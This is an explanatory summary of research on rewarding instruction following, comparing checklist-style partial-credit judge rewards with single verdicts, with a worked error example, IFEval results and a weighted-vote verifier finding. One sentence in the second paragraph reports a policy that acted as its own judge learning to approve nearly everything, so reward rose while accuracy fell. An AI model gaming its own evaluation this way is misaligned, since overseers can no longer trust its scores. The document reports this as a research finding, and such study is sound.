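*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards for following instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. A judge can give one verdict on the whole response or check each requirement separately, with the share of satisfied requirements as the reward. The paper shows that averaging several judgments reduces noise but also rewards incomplete responses. For example, a response might meet three of four requirements, and a judge might be right about each one 90% of the time, with independent errors. If only complete success should count, the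 ideal reward is 0, but the checklist reward averages 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.51. A single verdict has a lower error unless the judge would wrongly accept the response more than 51% of the time. For a response that meets only one requirement, that threshold falls to about 11%. Partial credit is therefore most likely to mislead the policy when a response almost succeeds.

In their experiments, checklist rewards raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points. The graded reward alone may not account for the gain, because checking requirements one at a time also gives the judge easier questions. When the policy acted as its own judge without safeguards, it learned to approve nearly everything, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

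The closest comparison to soft and hard targets in Gupta and Joshi's review comes from training without known answers, where the most common answer among a group of solutions is treated as correct. Researchers used a weak verifier, with a precision of only 25% to 39%, to weight each solution's vote. The resulting models beat those trained on plain majority votes in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard solutions made results worse. A correct answer can still win with reduced weight if enough solutions reach it, but discarded solutions add nothing to its vote.
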